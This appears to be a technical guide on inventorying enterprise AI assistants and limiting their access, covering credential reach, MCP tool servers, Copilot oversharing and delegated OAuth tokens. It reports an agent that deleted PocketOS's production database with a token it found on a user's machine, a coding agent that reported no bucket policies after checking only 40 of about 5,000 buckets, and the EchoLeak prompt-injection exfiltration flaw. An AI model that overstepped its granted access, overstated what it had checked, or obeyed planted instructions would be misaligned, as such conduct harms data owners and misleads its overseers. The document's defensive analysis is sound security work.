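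Juncker also told a conference audience that 98% of them had unsanctioned AI in their organisations. TechTarget gives no source for that number. Nearly every large organisation may well have some shadow AI, but a security team needs to know how much its own organisation has and what data is involved.

### What official frameworks require

GOVERN 1.6 of NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) calls for mechanisms to inventory AI systems, with resources that match the organisation's risk priorities. In its more detailed playbook for the framework, NIST recommends a policy that names the person or team responsible for the inventory and defines which systems to include and what to record about each.

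NIST prefers an inventory of every system, because a partial one may be less useful. At a minimum, it suggests covering high-risk systems and those in high-stakes settings. This minimum is sensible for tools the organisation already knows about, but less helpful with shadow AI, since nobody can judge the risk of a tool before finding it.

NIST is now revising the framework and will update the playbook afterwards. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. These topics have little to do with inventories, but the revision could also change other parts of the framework.

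ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, addresses the listing of AI tools through its items on resources. NIST compared GOVERN 1.6 with the standard's final draft and matched it to items on data, tooling, and system and computing resources, among others. An organisation might document all of these and still have no single list of its agents.

US federal agencies have had to list their AI "use cases" since Executive Order 13960 of December 2020, which also required them to share the lists with the public where practicable. A use case is a purpose, such as sorting benefit claims, so one entry may involve several models or agents. The order did not cover classified and sensitive uses, AI in national security systems, or AI inside common commercial products such as word processors. The Office of Management and Budget has since issued further instructions.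 The public can use these lists to learn what an agency does with AI, but a security team also needs to know which credentials each agent holds.

The May 2026 guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners is more useful for that purpose. It recommends giving each agent a distinct identity with its own cryptographic keys, and keeping a trusted registry that ties each identity to the roles it may perform. Systems should then refuse access to any agent or key not in the registry, which makes the inventory an access control as well as a record.

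The refusal works only if the receiving system can detect that an agent is making the request. If an employee gives an agent her own password, the login looks like hers and the system accepts it. The registry also doesn't stop people from pasting documents into a public chatbot, because no agent requests access when they do.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also recommend regularly comparing the registry with the agents that are running. The organisation should investigate any running agent that isn't registered. If a registered agent is no longer running, it may have left behind a working key, which the organisation should cancel. The comparison requires a separate list of running agents, so an organisation still needs the discovery methods.

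The agencies want a second registry for third-party components, and an approved list of tools, including versions because a supplier could change what a tool does without changing its name. The agencies also advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks that don't involve sensitive information. An organisation would struggle to show it had followed this advice without recording each agent's purpose and data.

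### The agents on GenAI.mil

When employees build their own agents, a list kept by hand can quickly fall out of date. Google executive Kelly (2026) announced in *Gemini for Government* that Google had added a tool called Agent Designer to the US Department of War's GenAI.mil in March 2026. The tool creates an agent from a description of the task in ordinary language. According to the department's *Launch of Agent Designer*, all 3 million of its personnel could now build agents without coding experience and share them with their teams.

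By mid-April, Pentagon staff had built more than 103,000 agents in under five weeks, according to an unnamed official cited in Breaking Defense's *Pentagon workers vibe-code 100,000 AI ‘agents’ to use on unclassified networks* (2026). Jacob Glassman, a senior official in the Pentagon's research and engineering directorate, confirmed the rough figure in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents* (2026), but said it took two weeks.

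Later counts are hard to reconcile. On 23 June, the department's Chief Digital and AI Office said that personnel had deployed "hundreds of thousands" of agents (CDAO, 2026). Its head, Cameron Stanley, then told a conference that there were more than 100,000 custom agents (Edwards, 2026). *How to scale agents across defense and national security agencies*, an undated Defense One page sponsored by Google, puts the number at more than half a million.

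These statements don't necessarily contradict each other. Stanley may have been using an old figure, or only some of the counts may include agents that staff tried once and abandoned. But the differences show why an organisation should decide what it is counting before it publishes a number, especially when the supplier benefits from a high one.

Usage figures give a better idea of how many agents matter. The official told Breaking Defense that the platform had recorded 1.1 million sessions by mid-April, or about 11 per agent on average. A session is a single use of one agent by one user. A popular agent can have thousands of sessions in a week, so most of the others had probably had very few. Some of the most popular agents drafted routine staff documents, such as reports on the lessons of an exercise or operation.

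At 15 minutes each, recording all 103,000 of these agents by hand would still take 25,750 hours, or about 14 people working for a year, and staff would be building new agents the whole time. It would be more practical for the platform to create a record automatically whenever someone builds an agent. The platform should already have the builder's name, the model, the connectors and the date, so the builder would need to add only the purpose and the type of data. A security team could then review the agents that have write access, sensitive data or many users. An agent that nobody has used for 90 days could lose its access until its owner asks for it back.

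The department has one advantage over most companies because these agents are on a single platform. The official also cited the agents' security authorisation as evidence of rigorous controls, but authorisation can't replace a record of what each agent does. It's hard to see how anyone could have examined 103,000 agents individually in five weeks.

Keeping track may get harder as the platform grows. Officials said that by September 1.7 million people had used it, about half a million of them heavily (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users' as Pentagon pushes forward*). Stanley said the department was looking at how to change the way it integrates agents and maps the workflows that involve them. The platform had added ChatGPT and Grok to Google's models the month before, and the department plans to offer advanced models on its secret and top-secret networks. Since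 those networks are separate from the unclassified one, a single admin console may not be able to list the agents on all three.

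## What code, documents and internal systems an assistant can reach

An inventory entry lists an assistant's connectors, but the assistant can often open things the entry leaves out, such as files with saved passwords. To judge how much harm the assistant could do, a security team also has to check for access that isn't listed.

### Granted, possible and used access

Granted access is what someone has deliberately given an assistant. Reach is everything the assistant can read or change, including through credentials it finds. Used access is what it has opened over some period, such as the last 90 days.

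An assistant might have access to document search and 12 code repositories, each holding one project's source code and its history. One repository contains a deployment key, a credential that programs use to install new versions of the company's software. The key also gives access to five databases. The assistant's permissions don't list these databases, and its owner may not know they exist, but the assistant can read the key and use it to connect to them.

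An assistant's reach is everything it has been granted direct access to, plus everything it can open with credentials found along the way. A security team can calculate this in rounds, starting with the direct grants and adding whatever the credentials found so far can open, until a round adds nothing new.

1. Start with the direct grants. Document search and 12 repositories make 13 resources.
2. Search them for credentials, which turns up the deployment key.
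3. Add everything the key opens. The five databases bring the total to 18.
4. Search the new resources for credentials. If the databases contain none, stop at 18. If one of them contains a password for the payment system, add the payment system and search that as well.

In symbols, *G* is the set of direct grants, open(*S*) is everything that the credentials in a set *S* can open, and ∪ means "combined with":

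R₀ = G

Rₙ₊₁ = Rₙ ∪ open(Rₙ)

The calculation ends when a round adds nothing new. *SoK* (2025), a review of research on trust and permissions in AI agents, describes similar methods that treat permissions as a graph and count every resource that a user or program can reach.

If the assistant has searched the documents and opened three repositories in the last 90 days, it has used 4 of the 13 resources it was granted, and it can reach 18. Its owner might remove its access to the nine repositories it hasn't used. That would cut its reach to 4 if the key is in one of those nine, but only to 9 if the key is in one of the other three, because the assistant could still get into all five databases.

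The calculation assumes that reading a credential is enough to use it, which isn't always true. A database may accept connections only from the build server. An assistant that can only search and quote text can't connect to a database, although it could show the credential to an employee who can. Ignoring these limits makes the estimate of reach too high, while missing a credential makes it too low. Underestimating is usually worse, because an organisation is unlikely to protect a database from an assistant that it thinks can't open it.

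### Why reach is hard to work out

In a cloud account, a program's access to a storage bucket (a container for files) can come from a permission attached to the program, a policy attached to the bucket, or a wildcard that covers every bucket. According to *Coding Agents Aren't Enough!* (Goldberg, Engelberg and colleagues, 2026), no system stores the combined result, so someone has to compute it.

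Goldberg and colleagues tested three systems on 28 questions about a real company's Amazon cloud accounts, such as which roles could read the storage buckets. Two were coding agents, Claude Code and OpenAI Codex, which had read-only credentials. The third was a product of Sola Security, where all the researchers work, that maps identities and resources before anyone asks a question. The researchers pooled the valid findings from all three systems, weighted them by importance and measured what share of the total each system had found. Sola's product found 55%, Claude Code 34% and Codex 28%.

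A vendor chose the questions and ran this comparison, so the ranking deserves some caution. The percentages are shares of the access that the three systems found between them, and all three may have missed some. Even so, the best system missed nearly half of that combined total.

In one of the errors, Claude Code looked at 40 of roughly 5,000 buckets and reported that no bucket policies existed, but 65 buckets had a rule granting read access to any identity. A random sample of 40 would miss all 65 about 59% of the time. The agent disclosed its sample size only in data attached to the answer. A security team can use an assistant to look for excessive access, but it should ask how many resources the assistant checked before accepting that there is none.

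### How much granted access people use

The largest recent measurement of granted and used access comes from two vendors, Oso, which sells software for managing permissions, and Cyera, which sells data security. They studied 2.4 million workers with 3.6 billion permissions. Oso's *Least Privilege Research Report 2026* (2026) found that workers used only 4% of their permissions over 90 days.

For this figure, Oso treats a permission as a type of action on a type of resource, so a salesperson who is allowed to read 500 sales records and opens one of them has used 100% of that permission. The study separately counted individual records and found that workers opened 9% of the sensitive data available to them.

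Much of the unused access belonged to people who never used the application. According to Cyera's *96% of Enterprise Permissions Go Unused* (2026), only 4 in 100 workers took any action in most applications, and those who did used 17% of their permissions. An assistant will often work for someone who uses the application, so 17% is probably the better figure for comparison. Even so, an assistant with the same account would receive about six times as many permissions as the employee uses.

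The published numbers are hard to reconcile. If 4% of workers used 17% of their permissions, and everyone had the same number, workers would use about 0.7% of all permissions rather than 4%. Active workers may have many more permissions than inactive ones, or a few busy applications may raise the total, but neither company explains the difference. Cyera also writes that 13% of workers can reach regulated data, such as health records, and that 31% can modify or delete it, which is impossible. In Oso's *We Finally Measured How Broken Permissions Are*, the 31% refers to the broader category of sensitive data.

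Oso acknowledges that its sample consists of companies that already pay for tools to manage access, so other companies may have more unused access. Both vendors also benefit if readers find the problem alarming. The general finding is still plausible, because giving a new employee a standard set of permissions is quicker than working out which ones she needs.

### Documents

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that searches a company's email, documents and chats. Microsoft states that Copilot opens only data that the user has permission to view. In this kind of search, the system finds relevant passages, drops those from files the user can't open, and gives the rest to the model, which uses them to write an answer.

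This protects a document only if its permissions are correct. Imagine that in 2019 an HR manager wanted to share a folder of reorganisation plans with five colleagues. The link kept failing, so she opened the folder to the whole company and forgot about it. For years nobody else knew it was there. Then an employee asks the company's new assistant whether his team is likely to change, and the assistant summarises the plans for him. The assistant has broken no access rule, because he has had permission to read the folder since 2019.

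He could also have found the folder with an ordinary search, but he would have had to guess the right words and then open the files one by one. Microsoft concluded from its own use of Copilot that "security through obscurity" no longer works. In its deployment advice, Microsoft describes oversharing as one of the most common risks organisations encounter with Copilot.

Petri's *Copilot Didn’t Overshare Your Data. Your Permissions Did* takes the inherited-access view described earlier, that the permissions are at fault. But the company also chooses how much to connect, and it could start with a few folders that someone has checked instead of connecting the assistant to every document at once.

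Sensitivity labels, as well as permissions, can limit what a document assistant reads. A company can label an email or document "Confidential", for example, and set a policy that blocks Copilot from processing anything with that label. In early 2026 this policy failed for some email. Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) quotes a service notice, CW1226324, in which Microsoft blamed a "code issue" for letting Copilot pick up labelled messages in the Sent Items and Drafts folders.

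Customers reported the problem on 21 January, and Microsoft was rolling out a fix by 10 February. Inboxes were unaffected, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot*, but sent replies often include the message they answer. TechInformed found no information in public copies of the notice about when the fault began, how many organisations it affected or how many emails Copilot had processed.

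The messages were in users' own mail folders, so the published description doesn't suggest that Copilot showed them to strangers. The harm was that Copilot processed confidential text that the company had configured it to exclude. A lawyer, for example, might have labelled a draft settlement to keep AI tools from processing it.

The fault also shows why a company should test such a policy after switching it on. Office365ITPros sent a labelled message about a fictitious "Project Bunny" and asked Copilot about it once the fix was in place. Copilot refused to disclose the contents. An administrator could put a message like this in every mail folder and repeat the question after each major update.

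### Code

An assistant that can read a repository can read old versions of the code as well as the current one, so it may find a password that a developer deleted last year. Configuration files may also name internal servers, which helps anyone trying to get into other systems.

With write access, the assistant can change what the program does. Many companies require a colleague to approve a change before it joins the main code, which limits the damage from a bad edit. But in the earlier example, the assistant's proposal started a build before anyone had reviewed it, so the assistant could run its code on the build server without approval.

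Build systems store secrets, such as the keys used to install software on the company's servers. A well-designed system never displays these secrets. It supplies a key to a build job when the job needs it, so whoever controls what the job does may be able to use the key without reading it. If an assistant can change a job, the calculation of its reach should therefore include anything that job can open. Companies can reduce the risk by withholding secrets from builds of unapproved changes.

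An assistant that runs commands on a developer's machine usually has the developer's access to files and networks. That access includes tokens that other programs have saved on the machine, often years earlier for unrelated purposes.

In April 2026 an agent used one of these tokens to delete the main database of PocketOS, whose software serves car rental companies. Railway, the cloud company that hosted the database, published its own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The agent was trying to fix something unrelated when it found a Railway token on the user's machine. Although nobody had told it to delete a database, it used the token to delete the storage volume.

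The token could access everything in the account, but PocketOS's founder, Crane, says he had created it only to add and remove web domains. In heise's *AI agent deletes data*, he says that Railway gave no warning that it could also delete production data, and that he would never have stored it if he had known. Abdelwahab largely agrees. Railway offered narrower tokens, including some for a single project, but its token page didn't make the difference obvious.

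Crane thought he had granted control of some domain names, but the token gave the agent access to the whole account. A scan of the machine for saved tokens would have found this one. The scan would have helped only if someone had then checked the token's permissions in Railway's systems, since Crane was wrong about them.

Tom's Hardware reported that Railway recovered the data. Railway's dashboard already delayed deletions by 48 hours so that customers could change their minds, and the company extended the delay to requests from programs. Abdelwahab writes that "this issue can't happen moving forward". That is true of instant deletion, but the delay doesn't stop an agent with an account-wide token from reading customer data or changing settings.

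Tokens that last for months are common. InfoQ (2026) reports a survey by Teleport, which sells access management, in which 67% of organisations used static credentials for AI systems. A static credential stays the same until someone changes it, so a copy in an old file may still work. Organisations using static credentials also had a 20% higher incident rate in the survey, but they may be careless in other ways too.

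### Internal systems and tool servers

Companies also connect assistants to internal APIs, the interfaces programs use to request data or actions from each other. An API might return a customer's address or issue a refund. The connection often goes through a tool server, which presents the API's functions as tools the assistant can call.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in late 2024, is the most widely used standard for tool servers. The assistant's software gets a list of tools from an MCP server and later forwards the model's calls to the server. The server often has its own credential for the system behind it, so the assistant may be able to use that system without receiving a password.

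Some tools only read data, while others take actions, such as editing a file or sending an email. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, classified 177,436 public MCP tools for the UK AI Security Institute and found that about 36% could take actions. The share of downloads going to these action-taking tools rose from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. A download doesn't show that an agent used the tool, and Stein notes that the figures may mostly reflect what developers were trying out.

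Much of the growth came from general-purpose tools, such as those that control a web browser. The distinction between reading and writing is of little use for these tools, because an assistant that can move a mouse and click can do almost anything the user could do on the same screen.

A tool server can also offer many more tools than a task requires. The official server for the code host GitHub has more than 90, including one that deletes files, according to *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025). The paper also reports that almost all programs that connect to such servers accept new tools automatically. If a supplier's update adds a tool that deletes repositories, the assistant can use it the same day. Access also tends to grow over time. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of MCP threats, describes servers that request extra permissions for new features and keep them after those features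 are removed.

Some tool servers run on the employee's own machine. *We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined the code of 2,562 MCP servers and found that 1,438 used the network, 1,237 used system functions such as starting other programs, and 613 used files. These counts don't measure danger, since a weather tool needs the network to get a forecast. It is more worrying that such servers usually run with little isolation from the rest of the machine, so the weather tool may also be able to read the user's files.

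Permission to use a tool should be separate from permission to see particular records. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) gives the example of a store manager's agent that is allowed to search support tickets. The tool can search every store's tickets, but the system returns only those from the manager's own store. If the company checked only whether the agent was allowed to use the tool, the agent would see tickets from every store.

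Even careful permissions for each tool may not prevent harm when an assistant uses several tools together. Suppose an assistant can call one API that saves a customer list to shared storage and another that creates a public link to a stored file. Both are reasonable for an office assistant, and neither exposes the list by itself. But if the assistant saves the list and then creates a link to it, anyone with the link can read it. A chain of calls can also extend outside the company, as in the earlier example of recursive trust. Practitioners in *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026) worry that such a chain may reach, through MCP, firms that the company has never approved.

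### Private data, untrusted text and a way to send data out

Access is especially dangerous when an assistant can read private data, also reads text that outsiders wrote, and can send data out. An outsider can then use prompt injection in that text to make the assistant send them the private data, for example by email, in a comment on a public website or through a request to a web address.

Removing any one of the three blocks this kind of theft. An assistant that reads confidential contracts and incoming email, but cannot send anything outside the company, can still follow a planted instruction and give an employee a false answer. It can't deliver the contracts to the person who planted it. Outgoing channels are easy to overlook; for example, a feature that loads a picture from the web also sends a request to someone else's server.

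*EchoLeak* (2025) describes a flaw of the same name in Microsoft 365 Copilot (CVE-2025-32711). An email from outside the company could make Copilot retrieve internal data and leak it, without the employee clicking on anything. The attacker needed no account at the company and no access to Copilot. Microsoft had installed several defences, including a filter for injected instructions and limits on outside links, but they didn't prevent the leak.

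INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10. Researchers at Aim Labs found it in January 2025 and Microsoft repaired it on its own servers in May, according to *Zero-click AI data leak flaw uncovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot*, a forum post based on press coverage, which also reports that nobody had used the flaw in an attack. Customers did not need to install anything, but they could not repair the flaw themselves. In May 2026, Microsoft published an advisory, *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), for another Copilot disclosure flaw.

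EchoLeak makes old sharing mistakes more serious. A folder shared with all 5,000 employees is normally open only to people the company chose, but an outsider could use such a flaw to try to get the folder's contents through any one employee's assistant.

### Remedies and what they cost

In the 12-repository example, the choice of remedy makes a large difference. The table covers the case where the deployment key is in one of the three repositories the assistant uses.

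| Change | Resources granted | Resources within reach |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 13 | 18 |
| Make the assistant's connectors read-only | 13 | 18 |
| Remove the nine unused repositories | 4 | 9 |
| Cancel the key and keep its replacement where the assistant can't read it | 13 | 13 |
| Remove the nine repositories and replace the key | 4 | 4 |

Replacing one key protects all five databases, and the assistant loses nothing it needs for its work. The company has to cancel the old key, because the repository's history still contains it even after someone deletes it from the current code. The main drawback is that someone must find and update every program that uses the old key. If they miss one, the next software release may fail.

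**Cleaning up permissions** fixes the underlying problem with shared documents, but it takes a long time. Microsoft advises administrators to look for sites with too large an audience, sites without an owner and folders whose permissions no longer match their site's. Site owners then have to review who still needs access. EPC Group, a consultancy, says administrators can request at most 1,000 of these reviews a month from Microsoft's standard report. At that rate, a company with 12,000 sites would need a year, unless its administrators wrote scripts to speed up the process.

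Cyera suggests that companies can remove unused access without anyone noticing. This is too optimistic if the evidence covers only 90 days, because an accountant may need some records only at the end of the year. Removing her permission would be safer if she had a quick way to ask for it back.

Excluding sources from the assistant is faster than repairing permissions. Petri recommends doing this first for the riskiest areas, since nobody can repair all the permissions in a large, old system by hand. Microsoft's *Restrict discovery of SharePoint sites and content* describes a setting that removes chosen sites from Copilot's general search and the company-wide search. The setting leaves permissions unchanged, so employees can still open the files directly, and another assistant with its own connector might still find them. It also doesn't cover personal OneDrive folders, and a change to a site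 with more than 500,000 items can take over a week to have full effect.

Excluding too many sites makes the assistant's answers worse because it can use only what is left, and Microsoft warns that results may be inaccurate or incomplete. Until July 2026, an employee's searches could still return recently used files from excluded sites. Microsoft (2026) then announced that it would close this gap and remove Copilot's buttons from those sites, so employees who work on them every day lose the assistant there.

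Microsoft also offers the reverse, a list of up to 100 sites that the search may include. Syskit's *Oversharing and Microsoft 365 Copilot* points out that staff may then be unable to find their own project files. Syskit sells software for managing these permissions, so it has a reason to prefer cleaning them up, but the objection is sound.

**Read-only connectors** prevent an assistant from deleting or changing things through its own connections. Oso recommends starting agents with read-only access and treats read access as a lower priority than the power to modify, delete or export. But for confidential documents, reading alone may be enough to cause harm. Read-only access to code also leaves any key in the code readable, which is why the second row of the table shows no improvement. An assistant with read access to a repository might use the deployment key to delete a database. Read-only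 connectors are also less convenient, because an employee has to make each change that the assistant suggests.

**Limits for each task** are narrower than limits for each job. *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) notes that if access depends only on the department, an engineering agent that summarises a short introduction to a project gets the same maximum access as one that repairs a live service. Limiting access by task requires someone to decide what each task needs, and users may not be good at this. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), 113 people without a professional software background took part in a comparison of three ways to control an agent. Rules users wrote themselves blocked less overreach than either alternative and did not reliably save time, although users had fewer permission requests to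 answer while the agent worked.

**Separate environments** keep an assistant away from live systems while it works. A coding agent can run in an isolated copy of the project, with a test database full of invented customers. The agent may then miss faults that appear only with real data, and someone has to keep the copy up to date. The credentials have to be separate too. If the PocketOS agent had found a token that worked only in one test environment, it could have deleted that environment's data but not the car rental companies' records.

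## Whose authority an assistant acts under

An assistant needs someone's permission to open a file. A company can let it use an employee's login, give it its own account, or issue a token that names both the employee and the assistant. The choice affects how much the assistant can open, whose name appears in the log, and what stops working when someone withdraws access.

Suppose an employee in the purchasing department asks an assistant to compare three suppliers' contracts. She can open 500 folders in the company's document store. The assistant's own account can open 200, including 120 that she can also open and 80 that she can't. The task needs three of the 120 folders that both can open.

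### The employee's own session

When the employee signs in, the document store gives her browser a session token, a temporary credential that saves her from re-entering her password. The assistant's software can attach the same token to its own requests. The store identifies her by the token and allows the assistant to open anything she could, including all 500 folders.

An assistant usually works this way when it runs under the employee's account on her laptop or clicks through websites in her browser. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025) points out that assistants that control a screen bypass the permission checks that companies build into their APIs. South wrote the paper for the OpenID Foundation, a non-profit that maintains sign-in standards, with support from WorkOS, which sells sign-in software.

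The store's log records everything the assistant does under the employee's name. If a folder disappears, an investigator can't tell from the log whether the employee or the assistant deleted it. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post on agent identity, warns that this undermines non-repudiation, the ability to prove who did something even if they deny it. The log can't help an innocent employee show that the assistant was responsible, or stop a guilty one from blaming the assistant.

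An administrator can stop the assistant by ending the employee's session, but this also signs her out. If she gave the assistant her password, it can sign in again, so she also has to change the password. Any other program that uses the old password then stops working until she enters the new one.

### A service account

An administrator creates a service account for the assistant and gives the account access to 200 folders, perhaps because purchasing, legal and finance staff will all use the assistant. When an employee makes a request, the assistant's software signs in with the account's credential. The document store checks what the account is allowed to open and may have no information about who asked.

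The assistant can now open fewer folders than it could under her session, but they include the 80 that are closed to her. It can't open 380 folders that she can, so a task that needs one of those will fail.

The store's log separates the assistant's actions from the employee's but leaves out her name. If the assistant's software keeps its own record of requests, an investigator can match the two records by time, though this is difficult when several colleagues use the assistant in the same minute.

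South expects many companies to add the model, its provider and its version to their service accounts' identity tokens in the near term. The document store could then block a version with a known fault, but the token still wouldn't identify the employee who made the request.

Disabling an assistant's service account doesn't affect employees' own access, but it stops the assistant for everyone, along with any other program that shares the account. A service account is best suited to work such as a nightly report, where no employee is present whose authority the assistant could use.

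### The 80 folders and the confused deputy

Suppose one of the 80 folders contains the legal department's estimate of what it would pay to settle a dispute with a supplier. The employee asks the assistant how much the dispute is likely to cost. The assistant opens the folder through its own account and gives her the estimate. The document store's rules allow this because the assistant's account has permission. She may not realise that the answer came from a folder that is closed to her.

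The assistant in this example is a confused deputy, a program that uses its own authority for someone who lacks it. The term comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which describes a "nearly true" incident at Tymshare, a company that rented out time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, which translated source code into a form a computer can run, had permission to write files in its own directory, where it kept statistics. Users could name a file for the compiler's debugging output.

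One user gave the compiler the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system let the compiler open the file because the compiler had permission, and the compiler overwrote the billing records. The compiler had authority from two sources, the user and its own permission, and no way to specify which one the operating system should check.

Making the compiler check for forbidden file names would have meant updating the check whenever someone added a sensitive file. Tymshare instead let the compiler state whose authority it was using, but some programs soon needed more than two kinds of authority. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that identify a file and carry permission to use it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file, but couldn't give it one for the billing file because he wouldn't have that capability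 himself.

Misdirecting an assistant takes less skill than misdirecting a compiler, because a request in ordinary language may be enough. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe an agent that installs security updates and can change files across a company's devices. A malicious employee outside the privileged IT group asks it to install an update and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its own permissions allow it to.

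If the document store checks the employee's permissions as well as the assistant's, it will keep the 80 folders closed. But an outsider can still use the assistant as a confused deputy. If a supplier plants an instruction in one of the contracts, and the assistant can send email outside the company, it might use the employee's authority to send the supplier other documents. The supplier could reach any of 500 folders through the employee's session, or any of 120 if the store checks both sets of permissions. Limiting the assistant to the three folders it needs would protect far more of them.

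### A token that names both

OAuth is a widely used standard that lets a program use someone's account with a token instead of their password. Apps often use it when they ask for permission to read a calendar. In *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, Jones, Nadalin and colleagues describe an extension that lets a program trade one token for another. They distinguish impersonation, in which the program looks exactly like the user to the system receiving the token, from delegation, in which the program represents the user but keeps its own identity.

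With delegation, the contract task could go as follows.

1. The employee signs in, and the company's authorisation server, which issues tokens, gives the assistant's software a token that identifies her.
2. The software also has a token that identifies the assistant.
3. It sends both tokens to the authorisation server and asks for permission to read three folders in the document store.
4. The server checks both tokens and the company's policy. Her token may contain a field called "may_act", which names a program that is allowed to act for her.
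5. The server issues a new token that names both of them, and the assistant's software attaches it to its requests.
6. The document store checks the new token, including its expiry time, and opens the folders.

The contents of the new token might look like this:

```
{
  "sub": "employee-4821",
  "act": { "sub": "contract-assistant" },
  "aud": "document-store",
  "scope": "read:folder-12 read:folder-31 read:folder-77",
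  "exp": 1791374400
}
```

The token's "sub" field names the employee as the subject, and its "act" field names the assistant as the actor. The "aud" (audience) field identifies the system the token is for. The "scope" field lists the permissions, and "exp" gives the expiry time in seconds since the start of 1970.

Naming the assistant in a token doesn't by itself restrict what it can open. Jones and colleagues leave the details of access policy to each company, so a document store that ignores the "act" field might open all 500 folders. An impersonation token can also be limited to three folders, but then only the employee's name appears in the log. A company therefore has to keep the token narrow and make sure the store uses and records both names.

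| Arrangement | Folders the assistant can open | Name in the store's log | What stops if the company cancels it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee's session | 500 | Employee | The assistant's work and her own |
| Service account | 200, including 80 closed to her | Assistant | The assistant for all its users, and any program sharing the account |
| Delegated token, with both sets of permissions checked | 120 | Both | The assistant's work for her |
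| Delegated token limited to the task | 3 | Both | This task |

Cancelling an employee's original token may not cancel the assistant's token made from it. According to Jones and colleagues, token exchange creates no tight link between the two, and whether a cancellation is passed on depends on the system. If the employee resigns and an administrator ends her session, the assistant might keep working until its own token expires. The tokens in their examples last one minute or one hour, so the choice of lifetime affects how long the assistant could continue.

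The delegated token may also stop at a tool server. South notes that MCP has not fully standardised how a tool server proves its identity to the system behind it. If the tool server uses its own service account to reach the document store, the store receives neither the employee's identity nor the assistant's, and the 80 folders could be open again.

### When one agent hands work to another

Suppose one of the contracts is in German, and the contract assistant sends it to a translation agent. If the assistant passes on its own token, the translation agent can open all three folders, and its actions will appear in the log under the contract assistant's name. With token exchange, the translation agent can trade the token for a new one, limited to the folder with the German contract. In the new token, the employee is the subject and the translation agent is the current actor. The "act" field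 can also include the contract assistant as an earlier actor.

Jones and colleagues require the receiving system to base its decision on the token's main fields and the current actor. The token lists earlier actors only for information. A company that distrusts an agent in the middle of the chain therefore needs to stop the handover when the authorisation server issues the new token. Its policy also has to ensure that each token grants no more access than the one before it. South warns that such chains lack clear mechanisms for narrowing access at each step.

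Two proposals are meant to improve the record of who passed work to whom. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, observe that the standard has no common rules for preserving and checking the chain of actors across several exchanges. They propose six formats, some of which disclose the full chain and others only part. A full chain is more useful to an investigator, but it could also reveal to an outside company which other suppliers were involved.

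*OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a consistent way to represent the actor in different kinds of token. Both proposals are Internet-Drafts, working documents that anyone can submit and that expire after about six months unless someone renews them. The version by McGuinness was due to expire on 1 November 2026, and the one by Prasad and colleagues on 17 December 2026. A company that builds on either may have to change its systems later.

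The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend that companies prevent agents from changing their own permissions, and that any delegation have approval, an expiry time and a recorded chain of grants. These rules are easiest to enforce inside one company. If a company delegates work to a supplier's translation agent, the two companies may share no server that can issue and check tokens.

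### Standards and official guidance

South considers the existing OAuth standards adequate for an assistant that works inside one company while the employee waits. The standards are less suitable when an agent works across several companies, continues long after the employee has left, or serves several people at once.

An assistant in a shared chat channel serves several people, who may have different permissions. If the purchasing employee asks for the comparison there, the assistant may check only her permissions and then post the answer to ten colleagues, some of whom can't open the contracts. South recommends matching an agent's access to the permissions of the people who will receive its output. In this case, the assistant should use only folders that everyone in the channel can open, or reply to her privately. South found no popular protocol that supports agents shared in this way.

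NIST's work on agent identity is still at an early stage. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) sets out a possible project for the institute's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE). The paper is a draft and consists mostly of questions, such as how to set least privilege for an agent when nobody can fully predict what it will need to do. Another is how to tell whether a user may see an answer that combines several sources.

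Booth and colleagues list existing standards that the project could use, including OAuth, MCP and SPIFFE. SPIFFE gives programs cryptographic identities, so that they don't have to share a fixed key. The centre plans to build examples with commercial products in its laboratory and publish a practical guide.

The project would not initially cover outside agents from untrusted sources, or assistants that only retrieve documents and answer questions from them. Leaving out document assistants creates a gap, because one with its own account can reveal the contents of a restricted folder just by answering a question.

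The draft received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the description of a conference session on 10 November. A threat-modelling group also submitted the OpenID Foundation's *Response to NIST Request for Information* (2026) to a separate NIST inquiry about agent security. The NCCoE project's web page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, announces a summary of the comments on the concept paper and invites further feedback on a rolling basis. (The page uses "SI", for super intelligence, where the concept paper used "AI".) The centre still has to draft a project description, so companies that need an assistant now can't wait for its guide.

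In joint guidance released on 1 May, CISA (2026) and its partners call for a permission check on every action, in addition to the separate identities and registry described earlier. They give the example of a customer support agent that checks its permissions only when it starts. An attacker takes over a scheduling tool connected to the agent and uses the approvals from that first check to manage customers' accounts. A check on each action could stop the attacker only if the company had since withdrawn the permission.

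The agencies recommend controls but do not specify a common format for delegated tokens. Companies such as Microsoft and Okta have developed their own products for agent identities, and South reported in October 2025 that these products had limited ability to work together. A company with agents from several suppliers may therefore have to maintain several identity systems and connect their logs itself.

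### Short-lived credentials and approval prompts

A credential that expires quickly is of little use to someone who finds an old copy. NIST notes that people often leave keys and tokens unprotected in settings files and logs. If the contract assistant's token lasts ten minutes, an attacker who finds it in a log the next day cannot use it. Many companies still use credentials that last much longer, according to the Teleport survey described earlier.

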